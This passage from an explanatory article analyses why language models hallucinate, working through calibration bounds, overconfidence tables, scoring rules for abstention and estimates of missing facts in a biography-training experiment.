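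The memory needed to avoid this grows with the precision required. A model that accepts every fact and a fraction ε of the falsehoods needs at least log₂(1/ε) bits per fact. With 10 bits per fact, it accepts about one falsehood in 1,000, and each additional bit halves that number. But if there are a million falsehoods for every fact, the model with 10 bits still accepts nearly 1,000 falsehoods per fact. Guo and Li saw the predicted tendency in small transformers trained on random strings and in larger models fine-tuned on book identification numbers. Unlike a guess from population statistics, these errors get as much confidence from the model as correct answers do.

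### Overconfidence lowers the floor but not the error rate

Kalai and Vempala's bound subtracts miscalibration, so a miscalibrated model could in principle make fewer errors. After the plateau, however, models become overconfident about people they have never seen, and this miscalibration doesn't make their answers more accurate. The table compares four models of the world with 20% missing mass. The minimum error rates leave out the bound's small correction terms, so one actual rate is slightly below its minimum.

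| Model | Miscalibration | Minimum error rate from the bound | Actual error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the plateau | 0% | 20% | 98% |
| Fully trained, 2% on each answer about a missing fact | 0% | 20% | 19.6% |
| Fully trained, 90% on one answer about each missing fact | 17.6% | 2.4% | 19.6% |
| States only the facts in its training text | 20% | 0% | 0% |

The overconfident model picks one answer for each missing fact and gives it a probability of 90%. Nothing in the training text favors that answer, so it is right one time in 50, as often as a random guess. The minimum falls from 20% to 2.4%, but the error rate stays at 19.6%, because a lower minimum allows fewer errors but doesn't guarantee them. Overconfidence only changes which guess the model makes about each missing fact, so to make fewer errors it would have to state missing facts less often, as the model in the bottom row does.

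Overconfidence also makes declining less effective. Kalai and colleagues propose instructing a model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold t, and penalizing each wrong answer by t/(1 − t) points. At a threshold of 50%, a correct answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses one point. The calibrated model declines the questions about missing facts and averages 0.80 points per question, while the overconfident model answers everything and averages 0.61.

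Miao and Kearns also found that the effect of miscalibration depends both on its size and on which groups of statements have too much probability and which have too little. When they varied only how often facts appeared in the data, without repeating examples to disturb the calibration, the size of the miscalibration didn't explain the drop in hallucination.

A model with low training loss can still be overconfident in this way, because minimizing that loss encourages calibration only on the kind of text the model trains on. In the biography experiment, that text never mentions the 16,000 held-out people, so measuring calibration on it wouldn't reveal confident errors about them.

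If we treat the 16,000 people left out of the training data and the 64,000 in it as one source with everyone equally common, the missing mass is 20% and the model's overconfidence counts as miscalibration. Estimating the missing mass from the share of facts seen once would give about zero, because each person in the training data appears about 32 times in 16,000 steps. The theorem doesn't justify that estimate here, because text that always leaves out the same fifth of the people isn't a random sample of all 80,000.

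Kalai and colleagues list such a mismatch between training and test questions, known as distribution shift, as a separate source of errors. Their example is asking whether a pound of feathers or a pound of lead is heavier, a question that may be rare in training text and may lead some models to answer wrongly.

### People who appear only once

The two explanations agree most closely about people who appear only once in the training data. The repetition explanation of the plateau starts from the fact that one biography of James Frida Zhu can't show whether Zhu has a fixed birthplace, because Shanghai would be just as likely to appear if every biography named a new random city. A second biography of Zhu that also names Shanghai is 800 times as likely if birthplaces are fixed as it is if they are random.

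If everyone in the training text appeared only once, the Good–Turing estimate of the missing mass would be 100%. Almost every new biography would be about someone absent from the training text, so storing the facts it had read would not help a model predict new ones. No model could predict them better than the population statistics allow. Its loss on new text would stay at the no-knowledge baseline however long it trained, because there would always be too little data about each person.

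The start of the biography experiment resembles this situation. Each person appears about once every 500 steps, so the share of people not yet seen after t steps is about e^(−t/500). We can compare the model with an ideal learner that remembers each person after one biography, once a few early repeats have shown that the answers stay the same. Its average loss on the next batch would be the share of unseen people times the baseline of 6.8.

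| Step | People not yet seen | Loss of the ideal learner |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 82% | 5.6 |
| 500 | 37% | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 14% | 0.9 |
| 2,500 | 0.7% | 0.05 |

At step 100, missing data alone would keep the loss close to the baseline. A model still on the plateau at step 1,000 has a loss of 6.8, of which unseen people account for only 0.9. The remaining 5.9 comes from people whose biographies the model has already trained on without learning the facts. In ordinary text, rare names keep appearing for the first time, so the share of unseen people falls much more slowly. Missing data and slow learning can therefore both cause errors throughout training.
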